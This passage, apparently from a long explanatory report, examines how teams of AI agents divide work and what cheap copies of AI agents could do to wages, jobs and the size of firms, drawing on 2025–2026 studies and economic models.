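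In practice the parts rarely take equal time. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) measures a team by its longest branch, since the lead agent can't finish before the slowest subagent does. Suppose the baker's permits subagent needs 40 minutes and the other two need 5 minutes each. One copy would take 50 minutes to do everything, so three copies are at most 1.25 times as fast. A fourth copy helps only if the lead agent can split the permits task. According to the paper, redundant subagents also inflate the measured speed-up. Three copies that run the same search in parallel do three times the work in the time of one search, but the operator gains nothing over running a single copy.

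*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each job consisted of 20 small programming tasks, and the researchers varied how many of these depended on one another. When they assigned the tasks in advance, jobs with mostly independent tasks sped up the most and mostly sequential jobs hardly sped up, as the law predicts. The median speed-up across all jobs was 1.36.

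When the agents had to divide the tasks among themselves, the median speed-up fell to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's finished work and started tasks before the code they depended on existed. The median number of failed software tests rose from 4 to 19. In self-organised teams, a fast agent could take over work that a slow one had not reached. This cut the average wait for the slowest agent in a round from 2.64 to 1.42 seconds, but did not make up for these problems.

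### What coordination costs

Splitting a job adds work. The lead agent has to write instructions and read reports, several subagents may each need to read the same background, and some searches are duplicated. In Anthropic's 2025 data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team used about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as the single agent.

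Dividing sequential work among agents uses many more tokens but saves little time. In the preassigned teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues studied, mostly sequential jobs took 5.83 times as many tokens on average and finished only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size but speed didn't, and agents used some of the tokens to encourage each other.

Messages can multiply quickly if every agent may write to every other. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for 8 agents and 496 for 32. If all messages go through a lead agent, the number of links grows in proportion to the size of the team, but every message has to wait for the lead to read it.

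Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, measured token use with 1 to 32 agents on eight web programming projects, such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, which they call the empirical optimum. But an operator pays for the whole team, and total token use rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent was cheapest. Eight might still be the best number if larger teams produced better software or finished it faster, but tokens per agent does not measure quality or time.

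An operator choosing how many copies to run has to weigh speed against cost. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) subtracts a cost for each agent from the speed-up. Suppose an operator values each multiple of speed at $10, each copy adds $1 of overhead, and a tenth of the job must be done in sequence. The best team then has 21 copies. They work 7 times as fast as one copy, which is worth $70, and cost $21, leaving $49. A hundred copies work 9.2 times as fast, but the operator loses about $8. The paper presents its own formula, which also allows for imperfect coordination, as an order-of-magnitude guide.

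### Single agents against teams

The two reasons to use a team are speed and better answers, and the early evidence for better answers looked impressive. In Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

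But the team in that comparison could use more tokens than the single agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. A single agent allowed more tokens might have closed much of the gap.

Kim and colleagues tried to remove this advantage. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and team design. All the designs had the same tools, instructions and total reasoning budget, so a single agent could take more steps than each member of a team. There were four team designs:

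- independent agents, whose answers the software simply joined together
- a centralised team with a lead agent
- a decentralised team whose members debated with one another
- a hybrid, with a lead agent and some direct contact between members

| Task set | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% |
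| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% |

The second column gives the success rate, and the last two give the change relative to it. The average change across all the task sets and team designs was practically zero (−0.3%).

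At one extreme, an analyst can examine a company's regulatory filings, the news about it and its operations separately, so three agents can go deeper than one in the same number of steps. At the other, one agent can craft a wall in *Minecraft* in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting. The teams spent much of their budget discussing this task, and made separate jobs of looking up the recipe, which takes a single step, and checking the stock, which every agent could already see.

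Coordination took a lot of effort even in teams that did well. A single agent averaged 7.2 reasoning turns, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, teams built on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

The researchers also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in the two programming categories. It did not hold for office tasks, where teams of debating agents did slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests, because the term that represents the rule in its statistical model was no longer a confirmed effect once the researchers allowed for having only six task sets.

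There is a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well on equal budgets. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the fact that a message is only a function of what its sender knows. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents derive from it. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

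*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Summaries can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An agent that reads everything, and uses it perfectly, can therefore do at least as well as one that reads only messages.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require combining several facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a certain film. They used open-weight models and Google's Gemini 2.5. With a budget of 500 reasoning tokens, single agents answered 39.0% correctly on average, and none of the five team designs averaged more than 38.0%. On one set of questions, however, two team designs using Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 66%, compared with 60% for the single agent. Tran and Kiela attribute some of the Gemini teams' apparent advantage to how the service controls the budget, since a single call tends to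 stop reasoning well before using all of it.

The theorem has two practical limits. First, models don't use long contexts perfectly, so Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when the context is long or full of distractions. Second, subagents that search the web add information, because they bring back facts that were never in the lead agent's context. This is why research suits teams better than puzzles that supply all the facts do.

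Newer models may have less to gain from teams. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Anthropic reported 83.73% on BrowseComp for the best single-agent setup and 86.57% for a team. This gain of less than three points is far smaller than the 90.2% of the year before. The comparison is rough because the tests differ and a model that already scores 84% has little room to improve. But the smaller gain fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a team helps most where one agent often fails.

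### Ten thousand agents on one problem

All of these experiments used small teams, and several held the budget fixed. In September 2026 OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work together, without a fixed budget, on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The question was whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which real fluids can't do. The agents proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

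OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run, which used an unreleased model. The researchers divided the agents into groups whose members could write to one another. They asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches.

Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later the researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started.

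People therefore did some of the lead agent's work by choosing the problem, dividing it into variants, moving the agents around and deciding when to share results. They also had a hint that the problem was worth the money. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI began after hearing rumours about work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. The two had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI, and the credit is still in dispute.

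The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of 10,000 agents. A team that size has almost 50 million possible pairs, so most agents can't have written to most of the others. Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would have cost $6.5 million. The estimate leaves out the text the agents read, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

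Amdahl's law limits how much extra copies can speed up a job of fixed size, but a search can grow with the number of searchers. If one hour of a ten-hour run has to be sequential, a hundred copies can do 901 hours' worth of work in that run, about 90 times as much as one copy. Computer scientists call this Gustafson's law. The extra copies are useful mainly for trying more ideas, rather than for finishing the same search sooner.

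More attempts help only if one success is enough, as it was here. Smithsonian Magazine explains that the question has a yes-or-no answer, and a single example of a breakdown settles it. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − 0.999^*N*, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and over 99% for 5,000. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the true odds rise more slowly. This is a good reason to push groups towards different approaches, as OpenAI did.

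Someone still has to identify the correct proof. Among 1,000 such attempts, about one would be correct, and many of the failures would look convincing. If experts had to read them all, the cost of checking would cancel the benefit of cheap copies. But checking a proof can take far less work than finding one. Once a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, software checks that every step follows from the previous ones. People need to confirm only that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted. OpenAI's agents needed another 17 hours to put the finished proof into Lean and check it.

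Checkable steps also help during the search. If one group proves an intermediate result, other groups can build on it without repeating the work. Merging is easier too, because a correct proof makes the failed attempts irrelevant and the lead agent doesn't have to weigh one report against another.

Other jobs share some of these features. *SwarmResearch* (2026) used a lead agent to direct coding agents on 15 open-ended optimisation tasks, where the aim is to keep improving a solution. It matched or beat the other automated methods on 13 of them. In one version, the lead agent only chose which earlier solution a subagent should try to improve, and could not suggest ideas or write instructions. This is manageable when software can score each solution. A business plan for the baker's stall has no such score, so generating 10,000 plans would mainly add to what the baker has to read.

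OpenAI's run doesn't establish how many agents the Navier–Stokes problem needed. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent running continuously for about a century. The Euler problem took about 5,000. OpenAI has not reported a comparison with a smaller team on Navier–Stokes, and it switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model during the run, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from the model.

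## What would copying and hiring do to wages and jobs?

When an employer can run copies of an agent instead of hiring people, the cost of the copies limits the wages people can demand for the same work. Economists disagree about how far this limit will fall and how much work it doesn't apply to. A short formula makes their assumptions easier to compare.

### A ceiling on pay

Take a firm that sells short reports on the state of roofs. One person visits each house with a camera, and another sits at a desk and writes the report from the photographs. A copy can do the desk work. Suppose that:

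- a copy costs *c* an hour to run and writes *q_A* reports in that hour
- a person writes *q_H* reports an hour
- checking a copy's report costs *v* more than checking a person's

A report from the copy costs the firm *c*/*q_A* + *v*. A report from a person paid *w* an hour costs *w*/*q_H*. The firm has no reason to pay more for the person's report than for the copy's, so the highest wage it will pay is

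*w* = *q_H* × (*c*/*q_A* + *v*).

Suppose a copy costs $8 an hour to run (*c*) and writes four reports an hour (*q_A*), while a person writes two (*q_H*). Each of the copy's reports costs $2 to write and an extra $6 to check (*v*), for a total of $8. An employer would therefore pay the person at most $16 an hour. At that wage, the copy works twice as fast for half the hourly cost, and the person keeps the job only because of the extra checking cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also holds that a task can be automated when running the machine and verifying its work together cost less than a person. It counts liability as part of verification, since an error can do damage until someone notices it.

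| Copy's cost per hour (*c*) | Extra checking per report (*v*) | Ceiling on the person's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | $6 | $16 |
| $4 | $6 | $14 |
| $0.80 | $6 | $12.40 |
| $8 | $3 | $10 |
| $8 | $0 | $4 |
| $0.80 | $0.50 | $1.40 |

Halving the price of computing lowers the ceiling on pay by $2, while halving the cost of checking lowers it by $6. With these numbers, the ceiling would still be $12 even if computing were free. Pay is most exposed in work that software can check, such as a mathematical proof written in Lean.

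The wage can be lower than the ceiling. If many people can write roof reports and have few other offers, they may earn $11 even when the ceiling is $16. If the legal minimum wage is $15 and the ceiling falls to $12.40, the firm will use copies and the job will disappear.

AI can also raise the ceiling. If software helps the person write five reports an hour, the ceiling rises to $40 minus the price of the software, provided those reports need no more checking than before. If the person just forwards what the software wrote, the firm has to add the $6 again.

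The checking cost is the checker's pay. If a checker earns $60 an hour and spends six extra minutes on each copied report, *v* is $6. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), the number of qualified checkers is fixed in the short run, so people check a smaller share of AI output as it grows. Firms that want everything checked then have to bid for the same experts. If the checker's pay doubles, *v* becomes $12 and the writer's ceiling rises to $28. Copying could therefore raise the pay of experienced checkers and indirectly support the pay of the people whose work it copies, as long as buyers insist on the checks.

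### Elastic supply and scarce chips

When demand for a skill rises and few people have it, their pay goes up. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives a small example in which six programmers face more demand than they can meet. Each earns 1.49 units, about six times the 0.25 she could earn elsewhere. The difference is a scarcity rent, the extra pay a worker gets because nobody can quickly train another person with the same skill. AI skill can be copied for the price of the computing, so this rent disappears.

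Suppose the roof firm's writers earned $30 an hour before copies were available. If orders had tripled then, their pay would have risen further. With copies at $8 an hour, the firm can meet the extra orders by starting more copies. The supply of copies is elastic, meaning that it expands without a rise in price, so the thousandth copy costs the same as the first and the writers' pay stays at or below $16. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) draws the same distinction between jobs and pay. The number of workers need not fall, but they become less scarce, and the premium for their experience shrinks.

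A shortage of chips changes this, and protects workers for as long as it lasts. The price of a copy is then whatever the highest bidder will pay for the computing power, so *c* can rise far above the cost of making and running the chips. If *c* is $20 an hour, the writers' wage ceiling is $22. If *c* is $36, the ceiling is $30, which is what they earned before, and if *c* rises above $36, the firm prefers people again.

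In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe how wages change as a shortage of computing power ends. In their scenario, new software can suddenly do a large group of tasks, but nobody has built the computing power to run it. People keep doing the tasks at first. As chips arrive, they gradually replace people and wages fall. Once chips do all of these tasks, adding more doesn't displace anyone else. The people have moved to other work, which becomes more valuable as the automated part of the economy grows, so wages rise again. Meanwhile, the return on computing power falls to the same level as the return on other investments. The recovery in wages depends on whether there is enough other work for people to move to.

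Scarcity of land, minerals or energy has the opposite effect in their model, because it limits how much capital the economy can build up. When these fixed resources receive 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years, labour is no longer scarcer than machines, even though some tasks always remain for people.

### Work that copies cannot do

When a copy can't do a task at all, *q_A* is zero and the copy doesn't limit what a person can be paid for it. The roof firm, for example, still needs a person to visit the house, and pay for the visit depends on how many visits the firm wants and how many people are willing to make them.

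Suppose an inspector earns $40 a visit and the writer earns $30 an hour, or $15 a report, so a finished job costs $55. With copies writing the reports, the writing and extra checking together cost $8. If the number of inspectors is fixed, the firm and its rivals can't serve more houses, and customers are still willing to pay $55. Competition for inspectors can then raise their pay to $47 a visit, which gives them the whole $7 saving. Inspectors gain in this way when the copied work and the visit are both necessary, cheaper jobs attract more customers, and few other people can do the visits.

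The third condition is the weakest, since anyone with a ladder and a phone can photograph a roof. If the displaced writers start taking these jobs, pay for a visit may fall below $40 even as the number of visits grows. RentAHuman already had far more applicants than places in February 2026. Even if only humans can do physical work, they won't necessarily be paid well for it.

Robots would again limit how much firms pay people. If a drone and its operator cost $60 an hour and survey two roofs in that time, and extra checking of the pictures adds $5 per roof, the firm will pay a person at most $35 for a visit. If a shortage raises inspectors' pay to $47, the drone also becomes a better investment.

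A legal signature works differently, because the law can limit who may supply it. If only a licensed surveyor may sign the report, displaced writers can't compete until they qualify. The protection depends on the licence and on how much work goes with the signature. A surveyor can sign only a few reports a day if each one requires a visit to the house, but could sign fifty if reading the copy's draft is enough, and the firm would then need far fewer surveyors. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* predicts weaker pressure on prices where regulation requires human responsibility, where errors are costly and where expertise is hard to evaluate. In the formula, the last two conditions make *v* large.

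Because of trust or taste, some people will pay more for therapy, a portrait or a sermon from a human, even if a machine could produce something similar. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society could automate but keeps for people, such as the work of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible. A government could also slow automation more broadly to raise wages, but the lost output would grow over time. In their simulation, the economy eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

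In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) doubts that buyers will keep insisting on human workers. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if a system imitated the best ones, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour, or would keep a sick child from superior care because it lacked a human touch. His argument is strongest when the buyer wants a result, such as a cure. It is weaker when the human is part of what the buyer wants, as when people pay to watch other people play chess even though a machine can play better than any of them.

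### Copied minds and subsistence wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what copying would do to wages. He imagined computers running detailed simulations of particular human brains, which he called uploads. In his example, an upload who is a contract lawyer agrees to be copied. The copy starts with a debt for its hardware but can earn a lawyer's fees, so it considers its life worth living. The same reasoning applies to later copies, so the copying continues until the fees barely cover the lowest income that she and her copies will accept. Most other lawyers may refuse to be copied, but one willing upload is enough to bring down the wage for all of them.

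In a later interview with Gizmodo, Hanson turned this into a rule. The wage falls to the cost of renting the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two capable minds to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $100 million and the cost is spread over a million copies, it comes to $100 per copy, or five cents an hour over a 2,000-hour year.

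Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds intelligent machines to a standard growth model. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs, and people's wages rise with output. Once machines are worth buying as workers, wages fall with the price of computers and could drop below what a person needs to live. In Hanson's calculation, economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year if computer prices halve every two years. People could still become richer if they owned a steady share of the capital.

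Whether the ceiling formula gives the same result depends on the cost of checking, *v*. If *c* halves every two years and *v* stays at $6, the ceiling goes from $16 to $14, $13 and $12.50, and never falls below $12. If *v* is zero, it goes from $4 to $2, $1 and $0.50. Hanson's lawyer fits the case where *v* is zero, because a copy of a trusted lawyer has the same judgement and needs no extra checking. An AI agent has no such history, and its copies can all make the same mistake. Hanson's argument is stronger for agents in another respect, because an upload has to agree to be copied and has a lowest acceptable income, while an operator can start an agent whenever the work pays for the computing.

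Hanson also allows for an exception. Wages rise with the economy if people keep spending a constant share of income on services that only humans can provide, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. In his example, a 5% share slows growth, so output doubles in 27 months instead of 18.

Copying can also be a bad investment. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes in which machines produce either consumer goods or more machines. If some machines multiply faster than they should and buyers can't tell them from the others, they take over production, and human consumption falls to zero. This result assumes that nobody can identify the faulty machines, which is a stronger assumption than that checking is expensive.

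### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh ask what happens to wages across the whole economy if AI gradually becomes able to do everything. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing each one needs. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and people must do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so doing more of one makes the others more valuable.

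Automation at first raises wages, because machines increase output and people's remaining tasks become more valuable. Later it lowers them by crowding people into too few tasks. The turning point depends on how much capital there is. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. If that ratio stayed fixed, labour would no longer be scarce relative to capital once machines could do about 82% of tasks, because there would be no more capital per automated task than labour per task in the other 18%. Beyond that point, some people have to do work that machines also do, for what the machines would cost. New investment postpones the turning point, so the paper describes a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

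They simulate four versions of the race. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task that people can.

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by about 1% a year and never run out | Rise almost as fast as output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
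| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Shrink suddenly, then slowly | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. The scenario with a burst of automation is perhaps the most relevant to office work today, because AI takes over many cognitive tasks at once and leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse in that scenario and later recover, but a worker who is 55 at the time of the collapse may have retired before the recovery.

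Korinek and Suh assume that an automated task needs no checking, so their collapsed wage is the ceiling with *v* set at zero. A persistent checking cost would leave wages higher. Korinek and Suh also assume that people can move between tasks without retraining, so wages might fall more sharply in reality than in their model.

Restrepo reaches a similar ceiling by valuing people's work by the computing power it saves. In the roof firm, a copy does in half an hour what a person does in an hour, so an hour of the person's work saves half an hour of a copy's time, worth $4. Restrepo's long-run wage is therefore $4 an hour, again leaving out checking. In his model, the price of computing power is what it could earn in its best use, so wages stay above zero even when AI can do everything.

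He separates bottleneck work, such as energy, logistics and science, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, including hospitality and the arts, which need not. Employers eventually automate all the bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently, but their pay is still capped because employers would automate the work if it became expensive enough. Because computing power keeps growing while human labour doesn't, workers' share of income approaches zero.

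Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI will be at least as high as in an economy with no computing power. If they were lower, a group of workers could withdraw, produce without computing power and earn more. People today earn more than that baseline because of the machines around them, so the proof doesn't rule out a fall from today's wages. Korinek and Suh's result, in which wages collapse to what labour would earn with no machines, is therefore compatible with his. The proof also assumes that people and computing power are the only scarce resources, and it covers only total wages, so individual groups can lose.

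Both theories depend on how soon computing power becomes abundant. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and a 2023 estimate of about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. By these estimates, the computers matched the computing power of 1,000 to 100,000 brains, while the world has billions of workers. The comparison probably overstates the shortage, because an AI program may need much less computing than a brain to write the same report.

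If chips limit automation, Restrepo expects it to spread gradually and each group's pay to change smoothly. If software is the limit, a group's pay can drop in a day. For example, the roof writers' pay would fall from $30 to at most $16 when somebody released a program that could do their job.

### The people who build AI and the people it replaces

Other workers may gain while the writers lose. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three types by their role in production:

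- Substitutable workers do tasks that AI can do, such as routine coding or translation.
- Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI and are also useful elsewhere.
- Final-goods workers, such as nurses and teachers, neither compete with AI nor build it.

In this model, people produce AI, so its price depends on wages. Substitutable workers compete with AI directly and earn exactly its price. As AI becomes more productive, its price and their pay fall. Builders' pay rises faster than output because AI companies and other employers compete for them. Final-goods workers' pay rises at the same rate as output.

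In the paper's illustrative settings, the three groups are equal in size and in importance to final goods, and builders and substitutable workers contribute equally to making AI. Employers begin to use AI when its productivity reaches 2. If productivity then rises to 3, the paper's equations imply that output and final-goods workers' pay both rise by about 5.5%, builders' pay rises by 46%, and substitutable workers' pay falls by 35%. The example shows that a small gain in total output can come with large changes in who earns it, but its settings aren't estimates of any real economy.

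If some translators retrain as AI engineers, the ratio between the two wages stays the same, even though there are now more engineers and fewer translators. The extra engineers lower engineers' pay, but they also make AI cheaper, which lowers translators' pay too. Retraining still helps the people who change jobs.

This is the ceiling formula again, with no checking cost. The model adds that copies may not stay cheap, because expanding AI raises the pay of the people who build it. It also gives a more hopeful result for substitutable workers, whose pay starts rising with output again once they have all moved into making AI. That depends on AI companies still needing them, for example to test and validate systems. If AI takes over that work too, their pay keeps falling.

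### Bottlenecks, teams and new tasks

Many economists expect human pay to hold up because the slowest necessary step limits production. If copies of an AI agent write a hundred times as many reports and one surveyor has to approve them, the surveyor's work becomes more valuable. Others add that automation has always created new kinds of work.

This view depends on how easily employers can swap people for AI. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of AI to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) calculates that, at its baseline settings, 10% more AI raises wages by 0.35% and output by 1.38%, and lowers labour's share of income by about 1%. The wage gain becomes a loss once the elasticity exceeds about 3. In the roof firm, the elasticity is infinite for desk work, because the firm switches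 to whichever option is cheaper after including the cost of checking. The elasticity across the economy could still be low if firms need both desk work and visits.

Imas and colleagues argue that people might also stay competitive with copies because people's strengths differ. In their example, a programmer scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores 1 at coding and 9 at writing. A firm needs both skills, so the model combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower score. Either worker alone scores 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and scores 5. A copy that scored 4 at both would beat either worker alone but lose to the team, provided it coordinated no better than people do. Adding a second identical copy wouldn't raise the score of 4.

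In the example, pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13 when the programmers team up with the writers, though nobody has become better at coding. *q_H* in the ceiling formula therefore depends partly on the team. If a good team raises a person's output in proportion to the score, which rises from 1.8 to 5, a $16 ceiling becomes about $44. The advantage lasts until copies score higher than the team, or until employers combine different AI models in the same way.

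New tasks are a less certain protection. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* points out that cheap agents make it worthwhile to commission work that was previously too small to pay for, so total spending on labour need not fall, though some of it would go to agents. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job is usually a new combination of old tasks. A prompt engineer defines a goal, writes an instruction, reads the result and decides whether to try again, all of which people did before. If AI can do those tasks, it can soon do the new job. New work sustains pay as long as it includes something that copies can't do, or can't do cheaply once the cost of checking is counted, and nobody can tell from past experience how long that will be.

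### What the evidence of 2026 measures

The best evidence so far comes from programming, where people have used AI agents longest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted every type of tool, including agents that work alone, the table shows estimated activity as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

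| Stage of production | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, so each is a very poor replacement for the other. In a simple two-part process with equal weights and this elasticity, 2.8 times as much code raises final output by 24%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

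The study also covered four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new products rose in most of them, but total use in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any. The new products may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study isn't a randomised experiment, and it leaves out software that companies build for internal use. Its results fit the view that copying lowers the price of one step, while the value of the whole still depends on the other steps. The study has no wage data, so it can't establish that reviewers now earn more.

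Other research suggests that the gains are uneven, but findings differ on who benefits. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a program to detect AI-written code in over 80 million contributions to GitHub from 2019 to 2024. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, AI had raised output by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used it for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced ones became more productive. An earlier study of customer support instead found the largest gains among beginners. This may be because support staff can use a suggested reply as it stands, whereas programmers have to notice when suggested code is wrong. Agents have improved a great deal since 2024, so the 3.6% is best treated as a starting point.

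Some creative markets show early signs of displacement. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of a stock-image website where AI greatly increased the supply of pictures and crowded out some existing sellers. Another study they cite found that the number of new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Both findings match what the ceiling formula predicts for work that buyers can judge at a glance or don't check closely.

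There is less evidence on employment as a whole. In October 2026 Imas and colleagues described a labour market with no big effects on employment, leaner start-ups, fewer layers of management, and steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work. They attribute this to AI already being competent at many tasks but still poor at coordination. They give this description in the introduction to a theoretical paper and don't measure the trends themselves. Total employment can also stay stable while pay falls in particular jobs, hiring of beginners slows, or work shifts from salaries to piecework.

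None of these studies measures hiring by agents. The GitHub data record what developers produce with AI, not whom their agents pay. A person who earns $25 from an agent for an afternoon's errand may not appear on a company's payroll, and RentAHuman's public postings show offers rather than earnings. To estimate the effect on wages, researchers would need to know which clients were agents acting without a person's approval, how much workers earned per hour when time spent on unpaid applications is included, and whether people would have been hired for the same errands through an ordinary gig site anyway. They would also need the checking cost *v* for real jobs, because *v* alone determines whether the ceiling in the roof firm is $16 or $4.

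## How would firms change, and who would receive the income?

The roof firm in the previous section employs its inspectors, but it could hire a freelancer for every visit and buy every report from another company. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms employ people at all when they could buy the same work on the market.

He answered that using the market costs money. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each job. Employment replaces these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within limits. This is especially useful when the buyer can't specify the work in advance. The roof firm, for example, doesn't know in January which houses it will inspect in June. Later economists added the costs of monitoring outsiders and enforcing agreements.

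Management has costs too, and these limit how large a firm grows. As a firm takes on more work, its managers make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. Coase concluded that a firm expands until organising one more job inside it costs as much as getting that job done through the market or inside another firm.

Agents lower both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work inside a firm. In the market, an agent can find a freelancer, agree a price and check the work. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to do such tasks at very low cost and to shift the boundary between what firms make and what they buy. Inside the firm, a lead agent can brief a hundred copies without a contract for each. Coase wrote in a footnote, using the telephone as his example, that most inventions change both costs, and that firms shrink only if the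 cost of using the market falls more.

The table gives invented figures for what it costs the roof firm to arrange one visit, on top of the inspector's pay.

| | Hiring a freelancer | Managing an employee | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $12 | $9 | Employee |
| Agents help mainly with hiring | $4 | $6 | Freelancer |
| Agents help mainly with managing | $8 | $3 | Employee |

Theory alone therefore can't predict whether firms will grow or shrink. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) still counts handoffs and checking among the costs of coordination inside the firm.

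### The case for larger firms

Hadfield and Koh suspect that the limits on firm size come from people. Much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to put into words, while agents can exchange information almost instantly. Most people would also rather not work, so employers have to supervise them, whereas developers could in principle design agents that don't shirk. If agents coordinate better than people, a firm could add branches and products without the rising management costs that Coase described.

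Growth could also reinforce itself, because agents produce data as they work that the firm can use to improve them. A roof firm whose agents have written a million reports could train a better report writer than a rival with a thousand, and could give every copy the improvement at once.

An agent's skill may also carry over to other fields, so the firm might move from roofs to boilers and insurance claims. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split their capabilities. In the model, as it becomes cheaper to keep different capabilities in one firm, and as markets come to need similar capabilities, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

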